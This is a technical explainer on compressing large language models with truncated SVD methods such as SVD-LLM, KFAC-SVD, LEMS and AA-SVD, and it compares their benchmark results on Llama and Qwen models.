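Whitening can fail numerically because Cholesky decomposition requires $XX^\top$ to stretch every direction by a positive amount. This condition is not met when the calibration text never uses some direction, or uses it so little that rounding error outweighs it. *SVD-LLM V2* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2025) tested the Cholesky step on two randomly chosen matrices from Llama 3 8B. It failed on one. It ran on the other, but the error was 22% above the theoretical minimum at a keep ratio of 0.8 and 70% above it at 0.4. The paper's own method builds $S$ from an SVD of $XX^\top$ and then decomposes $WS$, which reached the minimum on both matrices. *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) instead adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to $XX^\top$ before the Cholesky step.

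*SVD-Surgeon* (2026) points out that after whitening, the output directions are still perpendicular to one another but the input directions generally are not. Any later step that assumes a standard SVD will therefore give wrong results.

Whitening also relies on the calibration text resembling the text the model later processes. In the example, the retained part now maps $(1,-1)$ to zero, whereas the full matrix maps it to $(4,8)$. If an engineer calibrates on encyclopedia articles and users then ask for computer code, the truncation may have removed directions needed for code.

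### Weighting outputs as well as inputs

*ASVD* (Yuan, Shang and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used a scaling that takes less computation. A few of a layer's input numbers are often far larger than the rest, so even a tiny error in the weights that multiply them produces a large error in the output. To preserve those weights more accurately, ASVD multiplies each column of $W$ by the average absolute value of its input, raised to an adjustable power, before truncating the SVD. It then divides the columns by the same numbers.

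If the inputs are uncorrelated, $C$ is diagonal and this scaling comes close to full whitening. In the two-by-two example, both inputs have the same average size, so ASVD multiplies both columns by the same number and keeps the wrong component, as plain SVD does. Wang and colleagues give a similar case in the SVD-LLM paper. After ASVD's scaling, dropping a component with singular value 0.1 causes an error of 1.1, but dropping one with singular value 0.9 causes an error of 0.7.

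Both methods treat all errors in a layer's output alike, whatever their effect on the model's predictions. Fisher-weighted SVD, introduced in *Language model compression with weighted low-rank factorization* (2022), accounts for that effect using Fisher information. In practice, a weight's Fisher information is the average squared gradient of the training error with respect to that weight, so it is large for weights to which the error is sensitive. The method uses this information to give each row of the matrix one importance value, scales the rows accordingly, truncates the SVD and undoes the scaling. In the layout used here, each row produces one output number, so scaling the rows amounts to weighting the outputs.

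Fisher-weighted SVD uses one value per row, which discards most of the Fisher information. In their test on BERT, Hua and colleagues weighted every entry separately, but SVD can't solve that problem directly, so it requires numerical optimisation. Fisher-weighted SVD also needs a specific task and its training data, so it suits a single-task model better than a general-purpose one.

A two-sided weighting combines the two ideas. Suppose that compression changes the weights by $\Delta = B - W$. For one token with input $x$, the output changes by $\Delta x$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the model's prediction error with respect to this output, so that $\delta^\top \Delta x$ is roughly the change in the error. In a well-trained model such changes go up about as often as down and nearly cancel on average. What remains is a second-order effect, and the average square estimates it:

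$$\Delta\mathcal{L} \approx \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^\top \Delta x)^2\big].$$

Computing this for every possible $\Delta$ would require the Fisher matrix, which has one row and one column for every weight. For a 4096 by 4096 layer that is about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. A standard shortcut, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature or K-FAC, treats $x$ and $\delta$ as independent. With $G = \mathbb{E}[\delta\delta^\top]$, this gives

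$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta^\top \Delta x)^2\big] \approx \operatorname{tr}\big(G\,\Delta\,C\,\Delta^\top\big) = \|G^{1/2}\,\Delta\,C^{1/2}\|_F^2 .$$

The solution again comes from truncating an SVD, this time of $G^{1/2}WC^{1/2}$, and then multiplying by $G^{-1/2}$ on the left and $C^{-1/2}$ on the right to undo the scaling. If $G$ is the identity matrix, the result is SVD-LLM.

The output weighting can change which component is better to keep. In the example, suppose the prediction error is ten times as sensitive to outputs along $(1,2)$ as to outputs along $(2,-1)$. Keeping the smaller component of $W$ then leaves a weighted error of $4 \times 10 = 40$, while keeping the larger one leaves $19 \times 1 = 19$, so the larger component is now the better one to keep.

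| Method | Matrix it decomposes | What counts for more |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | $W$ | Nothing |
| ASVD | $WD$, with $D$ diagonal | Inputs that are large on average |
| SVD-LLM | $WS$, with $SS^\top = C$ | Input directions that occur often |
| Fisher-weighted SVD | $DW$, with $D$ diagonal | Outputs whose weights affect the task |
| KFAC-SVD | $G^{1/2}WC^{1/2}$ | Frequent input directions and influential output directions |

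### Why a few hundred gradients are not enough

How well the two-sided form works depends on the estimates of its two weighting matrices. *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* (2025) estimates them together. It computes the gradient of the whole weight matrix for each calibration text, then looks for the pair of matrices that best reproduces the statistics of these gradients.

*Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (Thoma, Groezinger and colleagues, 2026) shows that weighting the truncation by an estimated Fisher matrix breaks down when the estimate uses too few gradients. An estimate from 256 gradients has a rank of at most 256, so it treats changes to a 4096 by 4096 weight matrix as harmless in all but 256 of 16.8 million independent directions. Fitting a pair of matrices spreads this information out somewhat, but the fitted weighting still has nearly all its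 strength in a few directions. As a result, the truncation discards components that the weighting wrongly treats as unimportant.

In the two-by-two example, for instance, if the calibration data were the single input $(1,1)$, the estimate of $C$ would have rank one. The estimated error from dropping the component along $(1,-1)$ would then be zero, although the true error is 4.

KFAC-SVD, the method of Thoma and colleagues, estimates $C$ and $G$ separately, using each token as a sample. With 256 texts of 2048 tokens, this gives about 524,000 samples of $x$ and $\delta$, plenty to estimate two matrices with 4096 rows each. In one feed-forward matrix of Llama 3.2 3B, the effective rank of the combined weighting was about 3.1 million with KFAC-SVD and 64 with the older method.

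They also cut 24 matrices from two models to rank 128 and estimated the damage on text that neither method had used. KFAC-SVD did less damage in 23 of them. The test summed the effects over each whole text and then squared the total. The older method is designed to fit this quantity, so the test did not favour the newer one.

However, KFAC-SVD ignores links between tokens in the same text and, unlike SVD-LLM, needs gradients. Both two-sided methods assume that one pair of matrices can describe the Fisher matrix. *Generalized Fisher-Weighted SVD* itself reports that for some layers of Llama 2 7B Chat, a single pair may miss a noticeable part of the Fisher matrix. For image models, *Mind the Approximation* (2026) finds that the result depends largely on how well the pair captures the true sensitivity.

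### Dividing the budget among the layers

This settles which components to keep in a matrix once its split rank is known, but the engineer also has to decide how to divide the total number of parameters among the matrices. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers with seven matrices each (its feed-forward sublayer has three matrices instead of the usual two), so there are 224 split ranks to choose.

The simplest rule gives every matrix the same keep ratio, even though matrices differ greatly in their sensitivity to truncation. Yuan and colleagues found, for instance, that feed-forward matrices tolerate it less well than attention matrices.

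ASVD measures these differences directly. It factors one matrix at a time at nine keep ratios, from 0.1 to 0.9, and records the perplexity of the otherwise intact model on the calibration text. That takes about 2,000 runs for Llama 3 8B. It then searches for a single damage threshold for all matrices at which the whole model fits the budget. This is slow, and it equalises the damage across matrices instead of minimising the total. Truncating a large feed-forward matrix and a small attention matrix may do the same damage, even though cutting the large one a little further would free far more parameters than cutting the small one further.

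SVD-LLM V2 avoids the test runs by using the theoretical truncation error, which is computed directly from the singular values. It groups matrices of the same type, such as all query matrices, and removes fewer parameters from those with larger errors. But the average reduction within each group always equals the overall target, so the formula cannot move parameters from attention to feed-forward matrices. It also sets the reduction in proportion to one over the logarithm of the error, so large differences in error change the reduction only slightly. For two matrices with errors of 10 million and 70 million and a target reduction of 50%, it removes 53% of the first and 47% of the second. Consistent with this, Thoma and colleagues found its results nearly the same as those of equal keep ratios.

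Dobi-SVD learns the split ranks by gradient descent. A split rank is a whole number, so it has no gradient, and Dobi-SVD replaces the sharp cut by a smooth one that multiplies the $i$-th singular value by

$$\tfrac12 \tanh\big(\beta(k-i)\big) + \tfrac12 .$$

This factor is close to 1 for components well before position $k$, one half at $k$ and close to 0 well after it, and $\beta$ sets how sharp the transition is. Training adjusts only the 224 values of $k$ in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and minimises the prediction error plus a penalty for missing the target size. The gradient of an SVD involves dividing by the differences between squared singular values, so it becomes very large when two of them are nearly equal. Wang and colleagues replace these divisions with a small constant or a truncated series, which makes the gradient approximate when singular values are close together.

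*LACE-SVD* (Liu, Hao and colleagues, 2026) factors one whole layer at a time at several keep ratios and measures how much the prediction error on calibration text rises. It then picks one ratio for each layer to minimise the sum of these increases within the budget. Dynamic programming makes this quick by going through the layers in order and storing only the best total for each amount of budget used. On the first Llama 7B model, the method kept more parameters in the first seven and last five layers and removed the most from the middle layers. All matrices in a layer share one ratio, so LACE-SVD cannot favour feed-forward matrices over attention matrices within a layer.

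### LEMS: estimating the cost of every possible split

Layer-wise error model search (LEMS), by Thoma and colleagues, combines the free information in the singular values with a few measurements. Its estimated cost of factoring matrix $i$ to keep ratio $c$ is a product of three terms:

$$\text{cost}_i(c) = T_i(c) \;\times\; \frac{\mathrm{KL}_i(0.1)}{T_i(0.1)} \;\times\; \big(1 + b(d_i)\big).$$

$T_i(c)$ is the tail energy of the whitened matrix, available for every split rank at once. It shows how quickly the damage grows within one matrix, but not how a 10% loss in one matrix compares with a 10% loss in another. The middle term makes them comparable by setting the scale of each matrix's curve. It comes from one measurement per matrix, made by factoring matrix $i$ alone to a keep ratio of 0.1 and computing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's next-word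 probabilities move from the original ones.

The last term is a depth correction. $d_i$ is the position of the layer that contains the matrix, counting from the input, and for a model with $L$ layers

$$b(d) = \kappa\, \frac{\sum_{j=d}^{L} j^{-\gamma}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} j^{-\gamma}},$$

so the correction is largest in the first layer, where it equals $\kappa$, and shrinks with depth. It is there because the separate costs do not simply add up. When Thoma and colleagues factored the layers of a model one after another, from last to first, the total damage consistently exceeded the sum of the damage from each layer alone. The gap was especially large in Llama 3.2 3B.

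Choosing the ranks is then an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Let $z_{ij}$ be 1 if matrix $i$ gets its $j$-th candidate keep ratio $c_{ij}$, which leaves it with $p_{ij}$ parameters, and 0 otherwise:

$$\min \sum_{i,j} \text{cost}_i(c_{ij})\, z_{ij} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j z_{ij} = 1 \ \text{for every } i, \qquad \sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\, z_{ij} \le P_{\text{target}} .$$

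Off-the-shelf software solves this in seconds.

A made-up example with two matrices shows the effect of each term. Matrix A is in the last layer and matrix B is in the first. Each has 100 parameters, and their combined budget is 120. If A keeps 80, 60 or 40 parameters, its tail energy is 5%, 12% or 25%. For B, the same sizes give 2%, 5% or 10%. B is four times as sensitive as A, and the depth correction doubles B's cost. The table gives the estimated total cost, with the lowest in each column in italics.

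| Parameters kept by A and B | Tail energy only | With sensitivity | With sensitivity and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 40 | *0.15* | 0.45 | 0.85 |
| 60 and 60 | 0.17 | *0.32* | 0.52 |
| 40 and 80 | 0.27 | 0.33 | *0.41* |

Each added term changes the answer, including on real models. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B, solving the program with tail energy alone gave far worse results than equal keep ratios, even though the solution was optimal for that objective. Adding the sensitivity term made it beat equal ratios. Adding the depth correction then helped a lot on Llama but only a little on Qwen.

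LEMS measures sensitivity at a keep ratio of 0.1 but never uses a ratio below 0.3, so it assumes the damage stays roughly proportional to the tail energy over that range, though other reference points gave similar results. The exact form of the depth correction has no derivation. For each model and budget, LEMS tries ten settings of $\kappa$ and $\gamma$, compresses the model with each and keeps the one with the smallest KL divergence. The correction can therefore compensate for any error that varies with depth, whatever its cause.

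*Zero Sum SVD* also addresses the problem that a small output error in one layer does not guarantee a small effect on the model's predictions. It scores each singular value of the whitened matrices by its contribution to the prediction error and uses these scores to guide the truncation.

### How errors build up, and how to correct for them

Every layer adds its results to the same token vectors, so an error from an early layer becomes part of the input to every later layer, and the later layers add their own errors. *SAES-SVD* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applied SVD-LLM to Llama 2 7B and compared each layer's output with the original model's. Although SVD-LLM minimises the truncation error of every matrix, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, fell steadily with depth from 0.97 to 0.79.

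Thoma and colleagues cite a theorem that, in simplified linear networks, the error in the next layer is at least the current layer's error times the square of the smallest singular value of the next layer's matrix. That singular value is often well below 1, so the error can shrink between layers without violating the theorem. The measurements are therefore better evidence than the theorem that error builds up across layers.

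The whitening in SVD-LLM uses $X$, the inputs that a layer receives in the original model. After compression the layer receives shifted inputs $X'$ instead. Sinha and Fleuret (2026), in *AA-SVD*, lay out the options according to the error that each one minimises:

| Error to minimise | What it takes into account |
|---|---|
| $\lVert W - B\rVert_F$ | Weights only, as in plain SVD |
| $\lVert WX - BX\rVert_F$ | Original inputs, as in SVD-LLM |
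| $\lVert WX' - BX'\rVert_F$ | Shifted inputs |
| $\lVert WX - BX'\rVert_F$ | Shifted inputs, but aiming for the original outputs |

SVD-LLM partly corrects for heavy compression. After truncation, it keeps the input-side factor of each matrix and refits the output-side factor by least squares to bring $BX'$ as close as possible to $WX'$. But $WX'$ is the original layer's output for an input that already contains errors, so the refit does not move the model back towards its original behaviour.

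The last objective in the table does pull it back. Its solution begins with the matrix

$$P = XX'^\top (X'X'^\top)^{-1},$$

which is the best linear guess of the original input given the shifted one. One replaces $W$ by $WP$ and then whitens and truncates as usual, with the statistics of the shifted inputs. Suppose that earlier compression had simply shrunk every input by 10%, so that $X' = 0.9X$. The layer that fits $WX'$ would pass the shrinkage on, whereas $P$ multiplies by $1/0.9$ and removes it. If an earlier layer has discarded information entirely, $P$ cannot bring it back and only makes the best guess from what is left.

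SAES-SVD adds the last two errors in the table, in squared form and with a weight on the second. Working through the algebra, this amounts to replacing $W$ by

$$W\big((1-\beta)I + \beta P\big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\beta = 0$ the layer fits its shifted inputs only, and at $\beta = 1$ it aims fully for the original outputs. Hu and colleagues choose $\beta$ separately for each matrix, so that the $k$ components they keep hold as large a share of the energy as possible. To avoid a new SVD for every trial value, they fix the main directions at their values for $\beta = 0$, after which the best $\beta$ solves a quadratic equation.

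This criterion is questionable because the target that is easiest to approximate may not be the one that makes the model most accurate. In their own test, allowing the weight to range from 0 to 1 gave clearly worse results than keeping it between 0.25 and 0.75, so the results depend partly on these limits and not on the criterion alone.

LACE-SVD handles the shift less directly. It also refits the output-side factor by least squares, but with inputs collected from the original model. A plain refit on the inputs used for whitening would change nothing, since the whitened truncation is already optimal for them. Any gain must come from Liu and colleagues' uneven weighting of samples, from a different calibration sample or from repairing numerical error.

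A further step in LACE-SVD applies only to the two matrices in each layer that write into the token's vector. It sets a target 70% of the way from the compressed output to the original output and refits the output-side factor to that target. It keeps the change only if it brings the whole layer's output closer to the original. The 70% came from trying several values, and 80% did much worse than either 70% or 100%. The effect should vary smoothly with this value, so the result looks more like noise than a real optimum.

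After AA-SVD factors all the matrices in a layer, it trains the factors together with the layer's small remaining parameters, so that the layer's output on shifted inputs matches the original layer's output on original inputs. Because the factors are trained together, changes in one matrix can offset errors in another. The calibration sample is enough because AA-SVD trains only one layer at a time.

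This refinement matters more than the choice of objective. Without it, the best objective was to reproduce the original outputs from the shifted inputs, as the argument above suggests. With refinement, the plain SVD-LLM objective gave the best starting point, and Sinha and Fleuret use it in their final method. Even plain SVD, which is useless by itself, gave usable results after refinement. The final factors form a low-rank replacement for $W$ but are no longer strictly components of it, because training has changed them.

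The refinement also undermines the methods for dividing the budget. ASVD, LACE-SVD and LEMS all measure how much damage a cut does when the rest of the model is intact, but in AA-SVD the rest of the layer is later adjusted to the cut. Sinha and Fleuret therefore give every matrix the same keep ratio, and leave choosing ranks with the refinement in mind to future work.

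## How fast does accuracy fall as the retained part shrinks?

At a keep ratio of 0.9, the best current methods nearly match the original model. At 0.8 the damage is easy to measure, and at 0.6 many compressed models are close to useless. Accuracy starts to fall early because a square matrix must lose 55% of its components to shrink by 10%. The rate of loss depends on the model, the method and the test, so results for the same method can range from excellent to very poor across papers.

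### Five methods under one protocol

Shao and colleagues built LowRankArena because the published results weren't comparable. In 76 public reviews of recent SVD compression papers, reviewers repeatedly complained that the papers tested few models, calculated compressed model size in different ways, seldom timed a whole request and often came without usable code.

Counting savings from lower precision towards the ratio can change a result substantially. Sinha and Fleuret list Dobi-SVD's results on the first Llama 7B model with and without this step, known as "remapping". At a nominal keep ratio of 0.4, perplexity on WikiText-2 is 46.18 without it and 9.95 with it.

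LowRankArena tests every method with the same definition of the keep ratio, numerical precision, test versions and software for running the models. It covers ASVD, SVD-LLM and Dobi-SVD, which are described above, as well as Basis Sharing and MoDeGPT. Basis Sharing lets neighbouring layers share one of their two thin factors. MoDeGPT decomposes pairs of matrices within a layer together, so it is better described as related to the SVD cut than as an example of it. No method gets further training after the cut.

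Shao and colleagues measure each compressed model's perplexity on WikiText-2 and C4, and its accuracy on seven multiple-choice tests of common sense, science and reading. All five methods calibrate on WikiText-2, so C4 is the fairer perplexity test. They also released over three terabytes of compressed models so that later papers can compare against the same files.

The methods still differ in how much calibration text they use, because each keeps its default, from 32 sequences for ASVD to 256 for SVD-LLM. To test whether this determines the ranking, Shao and colleagues ran four of the methods on Llama-3.1-8B with the same 256 sequences. The ranking stayed the same across three random draws from WikiText-2. When they drew the sequences from C4 instead, only SVD-LLM and Basis Sharing, which were nearly tied, swapped places.

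### The cliff

The table gives results from this shared protocol for SVD-LLM, the standard whitening method, and for MoDeGPT, which did best on the Llama models.

| Model | Keep ratio | C4 perplexity, SVD-LLM | C4 perplexity, MoDeGPT | Multiple choice, SVD-LLM | Multiple choice, MoDeGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1-7B | 1.0 | 7.20 | 7.20 | 64.9% | 64.9% |
| | 0.8 | 16.42 | 10.87 | 50.1% | 55.2% |
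| | 0.6 | 55.03 | 23.40 | 39.9% | 50.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 9.10 | 9.10 | 71.6% | 71.6% |
| | 0.8 | 80.94 | 17.68 | 51.6% | 59.0% |
| | 0.6 | 1187.78 | 51.82 | 36.0% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0 | 11.78 | 11.78 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| | 0.8 | 33.90 | 22.46 | 59.5% | 59.7% |
| | 0.6 | 112.01 | 55.66 | 42.5% | 45.7% |

On Llama-3.1-8B, SVD-LLM falls off a cliff. The probability that the model typically gives to the correct next token drops from about one in nine to one in 81 at a keep ratio of 0.8, and to one in 1,188 at 0.6. By then multiple-choice accuracy is 36.0%, and guessing would score 35.7%. (Three of the seven tests offer two answers and four offer four, so guessing averages $(3 \times 50 + 4 \times 25)/7$.)

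MoDeGPT holds up much better, with a perplexity of 51.82 at 0.6. That is still almost six times the original.

Shao and colleagues also tested Llama-2-7B and Qwen3-8B on a finer grid of sizes, with SVD-LLM V2 as a sixth method. The next table shows the best score among the six methods at each size. No single method achieves all of these scores, so the table makes the results look better than those of any one method.

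| Keep ratio | Llama-2-7B, lowest C4 perplexity | Llama-2-7B, highest multiple-choice score | Qwen3-8B, lowest C4 perplexity | Qwen3-8B, highest multiple-choice score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.11 | 66.6% | 11.78 | 70.4% |
| 0.8 | 10.97 | 60.6% | 20.54 | 64.1% |
| 0.7 | 14.83 | 56.7% | 32.74 | 53.3% |
| 0.6 | 46.35 | 51.4% | 55.66 | 46.9% |
| 0.5 | 88.99 | 44.8% | 115.98 | 40.1% |
| 0.4 | 146.22 | 39.2% | 272.39 | 37.9% |

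With the best method at each size, Qwen3's decline looks gradual but steepens as the model shrinks. Removing each further tenth of the parameters multiplies perplexity by 1.6 at first and by 2.3 at the end. Llama-2 declines abruptly between 0.7 and 0.6 of the parameters kept, because MoDeGPT's perplexity rises from 14.83 to 93.72 and Basis Sharing becomes the best method.

Some sudden drops in accuracy are probably caused by numerical instability. On Llama-2-7B at 0.6, the first version of SVD-LLM has a WikiText-2 perplexity of about 571,000, which is worse than its score at 0.5 and far worse than giving all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary equal probability. SVD-LLM V2, which minimises the same error with a more stable calculation, scores 26.71. Thoma and colleagues, and Sinha and Fleuret, both got about 16 with the original SVD-LLM.

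The ranking of the methods also changes from model to model. By the combined score that Shao and colleagues use, ASVD ranks second on Llama-1 at a keep ratio of 0.8, last on Llama-3.1 and first on Qwen3. Its C4 perplexities on these models are 11.04, 1281.96 and 20.54, respectively.

### Why Llama-3.1 breaks sooner than Llama-1

At a retained ratio of 0.8, SVD-LLM multiplies the C4 perplexity of Llama-1 by 2.3 and that of Llama-3.1 by 8.9. At 0.6, the factors are 7.6 and 131. Model age alone can't explain the difference, even if newer models use their weights more fully because they trained on more text. Qwen3 is newer than Llama-3.1, and its factors are only 2.9 and 9.5.

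The experiments by Thoma and colleagues provide two better clues, both from Llama 3 8B, the close predecessor of Llama-3.1-8B. Errors that build up across layers seem to hurt Llama 3 8B more than Qwen3-8B. The depth correction in LEMS lowered WikiText-2 perplexity at 0.6 from 27.56 to 16.08 on Llama 3 8B, but only from 15.58 to 15.07 on Qwen3-8B. If errors simply added up in both models, the correction should have helped both about equally.

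Llama 3 also seems to rely more than Qwen3 or Llama-1 on directions that are important but not common in its inputs. SVD-LLM accounts only for how frequent inputs are, while KFAC-SVD also weights each output by its effect on the prediction. With equal keep ratios of 0.6, switching from SVD-LLM to KFAC-SVD cuts perplexity from 136.19 to 33.97 for Llama 3 8B, from 28.77 to 18.00 for Qwen3-8B, and from 13.74 to 11.12 for Llama-1.

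These clues describe how the model fails, but they don't explain what in its training made it that way or account for all of the damage. At 0.6, MoDeGPT multiplies C4 perplexity by 3.3 on Llama-1, 4.7 on Qwen3 and 5.7 on Llama-3.1. Even with this more robust method, Llama-3.1 is still the most fragile of the three, though by a far smaller margin.

The choice of calibration text explains part of the sharp rise in C4 perplexity. Thoma and colleagues calibrated SVD-LLM on Llama 3 8B with FineWeb web pages instead of WikiText-2. At a keep ratio of 0.7, this lowered C4 perplexity from 376 to 86 but raised WikiText-2 perplexity from 35 to 182. At this size, the retained part cannot model both kinds of text well, and it does worse on the kind unlike the calibration text.

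### What multiple-choice scores hide

A multiple-choice test only requires the model to rank a few given answers, without writing any text. The right answer can still rank first when the model gives all the answers much lower probabilities. This is how SVD-LLM at 0.8 can score above chance on all seven tests with Llama-3.1 while predicting web text nine times worse than the original model.

Raw accuracy also makes the damage look smaller than it is, because it includes what a model would score by guessing. ASVD's average of 35.3% on Llama-3.1 at 0.8 is about half of the original 71.6%, but it is no better than guessing. SVD-LLM's 51.6% at the same size is 72% of the original score, but its margin over guessing is only 44% of the original's.

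A single test can be even more misleading. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1 compressed with MoDeGPT scores 41.2% at a keep ratio of 0.8. Shao and colleagues found that the compressed model answers "yes" to only 3.6% of the questions, although "yes" is correct for 62.2%. Repeating the compression with other samples of WikiText-2 changed the BoolQ score by up to 27 points and the average of the other six tests by 0.3.

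At 0.6 the same method's apparent recovery to exactly 62.2% on BoolQ matches the score a model gets by always answering "yes". Several of the worst compressed models score 37.8%, which is what always answering "no" gives. Without BoolQ, MoDeGPT's average on Llama-3.1 falls from 69.6% in the original to 61.9% at 0.8 and 48.4% at 0.6, where guessing would give 33.3%. This average falls more steeply between 0.8 and 0.6 than the seven-test average does.

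Models fail much earlier on tasks where they have to write out an answer. Shao and colleagues tested instruction-tuned versions of the models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the models solve step by step. The table gives the best result among six methods.

| Model | Original | Keep ratio 0.8 | Keep ratio 0.7 | Keep ratio 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 76.7% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
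| Qwen3-8B | 88.3% | 31.8% | 8.6% | 0.7% |

The contrast is clearest with MoDeGPT. At 0.8, the Llama model scores 31.6% on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, compared with 37.4% for the original model, but it solves none of the GSM8K problems. Its score on IFEval, which tests whether replies follow explicit instructions such as a word limit, falls from 75.6% to 11.6%.

A small loss of per-token accuracy can greatly reduce accuracy on long solutions. If a solution takes 100 tokens and any wrong token ruins it, a model that picks an acceptable token 99% of the time gets 37% of its solutions right, and one that does so 95% of the time gets fewer than 1% right. Real solutions can tolerate some wrong tokens, though. Shao and colleagues treat these scores as secondary evidence because they depend on the prompt's wording, but a fall from 76.7% to 4.7% is too large for wording to explain.

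Accuracy falls more on mathematics than on common-sense questions, even when the mathematics is multiple-choice. On MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems, the base version of Qwen3-8B drops from 54.2% to 42.0% with 0.8 of the model retained, using the best method, and to 25.3% with 0.6 retained. On the mathematics part of the MMLU exam it drops from 72.9% to 46.0% and then 30.7%, where guessing gives 25%. Llama-1 scored only 27.8% on that exam before compression, which is why it appears to lose nothing.

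Thoma and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B, compressed with KFAC-SVD, what the responsibility of an AI assistant is. With 10% of the parameters removed, the answer was sensible. With 20% removed, it stayed on the subject but digressed about a "Dark Side". With 30% removed, the model produced mostly grammatical sentences about somebody's assignment, unrelated to the question. These are single samples, but they fit the scores.

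None of these tests covers rarely mentioned facts or refusals of harmful requests. LASER's gains on rarely mentioned facts came from cutting a single matrix, and there is little reason to expect the same when every matrix loses most of its components. Shao and colleagues warn that compression may weaken a model's safety training unpredictably, and advise anyone who deploys a compressed model to retest it.

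### Results from the newer methods' developers

For three of the methods from 2026, the scores come from their developers' papers rather than the shared protocol. The table uses Llama-1-7B because all three methods have results for it. The uncompressed model's C4 perplexity is 7.20 in the shared protocol and 7.34 in the developers' papers, which is close enough for a rough comparison.

| Method | Source of the number | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
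|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM | Shared protocol, Shao and colleagues | 16.42 | 55.03 | not listed |
| MoDeGPT | Shared protocol, Shao and colleagues | 10.87 | 23.40 | not listed |
| LACE-SVD | Its developers, Liu and colleagues | 10.99 | 21.30 | 72.15 |
| AA-SVD | Its developers, Sinha and Fleuret | 12.04 | 18.97 | 46.14 |
| KFAC-SVD with LEMS | Its developers, Thoma and colleagues | 9.15 | 18.98 | not listed |

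Progress since MoDeGPT (2024) looks modest on C4, where the best newer methods lower perplexity from about 23 to 19 at a retained fraction of 0.6. The gains look much larger on WikiText-2, where AA-SVD scores 8.35 and MoDeGPT 12.43 at the same fraction. But WikiText-2 scores partly measure how well a method fits its own sample, because AA-SVD trains its factors on text from WikiText-2 and the others calibrate on it. KFAC-SVD with LEMS scores worse than AA-SVD on WikiText-2, at 9.17, but the same on C4.

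On Llama 3 8B, LEMS with KFAC-SVD reaches a WikiText-2 perplexity of 8.04 at a retained ratio of 0.8 and 16.08 at 0.6. Its C4 perplexities at those ratios are 16.91 and 63.83, while MoDeGPT's on Llama-3.1-8B in the shared protocol are 17.68 and 51.82. LEMS is slightly better on C4 at 0.8 and worse at 0.6, though the comparison is loose because the two base models differ.

LEMS clearly beat other ways of dividing the budget among the matrices, at least in its developers' tests, which kept the decomposition fixed and changed only the ranks. At a keep ratio of 0.8, it raised average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests from 50.8% to 56.8% on Llama 3 8B and from 54.2% to 59.0% on Qwen3-8B, compared with using the same keep ratio for every matrix. At 0.9, it nearly matched the original model's accuracy on Llama 3 8B, with 61.8% against 63.3%, and had a C4 perplexity of 10.90 against 9.47.

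The benefit of KFAC-SVD alone is clearest with equal ranks. On Llama 3 8B at 0.7, SVD-LLM gives a WikiText-2 perplexity of 34.64 and KFAC-SVD 16.23. Adding LEMS to KFAC-SVD lowers perplexity to 10.71. The better decomposition matters less once the ranks are well chosen. On Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, Thoma and colleagues found that the two decompositions are nearly level when both use LEMS, and SVD-LLM is ahead by about 0.3 points of accuracy. An engineer who doesn't want to compute gradients for the decomposition can probably skip them and focus on choosing good ranks.

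Thoma and colleagues reimplemented several rival methods published at about the same time. Of these, Zero Sum SVD was the most similar to LEMS in how it divides the budget. At a retained ratio of 0.8, its perplexity on Llama 3 8B was 8.72, against 8.04 for LEMS. At 0.6 the perplexity gap widened, but Zero Sum SVD had higher accuracy on Qwen3-8B, 46.6% against 45.6%.

#### At 70 billion parameters

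For Llama-3.1-70B at a keep ratio of 0.8, Thoma and colleagues report these results with KFAC-SVD:

| | Original | Equal keep ratios | LEMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 perplexity | 2.81 | 7.94 | 4.53 |
| C4 perplexity | 7.65 | 21.42 | 18.50 |
| Accuracy on six multiple-choice tests | 68.95% | 62.61% | 66.60% |

With equal keep ratios, the large model loses 6 points of accuracy, compared with 12.5 for the smaller Llama 3 8B. However, its perplexity rises to 2.8 times the original on both texts. LEMS brings a 43% improvement on WikiText-2 but only 14% on C4, which again suggests that much of the gain depends on the calibration text.

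The shared protocol has no results to compare with these 70B figures. Shao and colleagues tried to compress the same model to 0.6 on one Nvidia H200 using the five methods' released code, but every attempt failed. One program needed an outdated library, others ran out of memory, and another crashed in a standard numerical routine. Shao and colleagues attribute the failures to unfinished software, not to limits of the methods.

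#### How far the numbers agree

Several teams have run SVD-LLM on the 8B models of the Llama 3 generation, and their results give a rough idea of how reproducible the scores are. At a retained ratio of 0.8, the WikiText-2 perplexity is 14.83 for Shao and colleagues, 14.61 for Thoma and colleagues and 14.16 for Sinha and Fleuret. At 0.6, the scores are 199.84, 136.19 and 76.31, in the same order. Once perplexity has risen this sharply, the model has broken and the exact score means little.

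Shao and colleagues report a WikiText-2 perplexity of 557 for Dobi-SVD on Llama-3.1-8B at a retained ratio of 0.8, while Thoma and colleagues report 31.54 on Llama 3 8B at 0.7, where less of the model is kept. The most likely reason is that the released code, which the shared protocol runs with its default settings, doesn't carry over to newer models. A poor ranking in LowRankArena can therefore come from a weak method or just from fragile code.

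### How much further training recovers

LowRankArena does not include training after truncation, and Shao and colleagues say their rankings might change with it. Among the newer papers, Sinha and Fleuret provide the cleanest measurement of its effect. They scored Llama-1-7B before and after AA-SVD's layer-by-layer refinement, using 256 text samples for calibration.

| Keep ratio | Starting point | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
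|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Plain SVD | about 20,000 | 7.35 | 31% | 50% |
| 0.8 | Whitened SVD | 7.89 | 6.89 | 45% | 50% |
| 0.6 | Plain SVD | about 500,000 | 10.93 | 30% | 45% |
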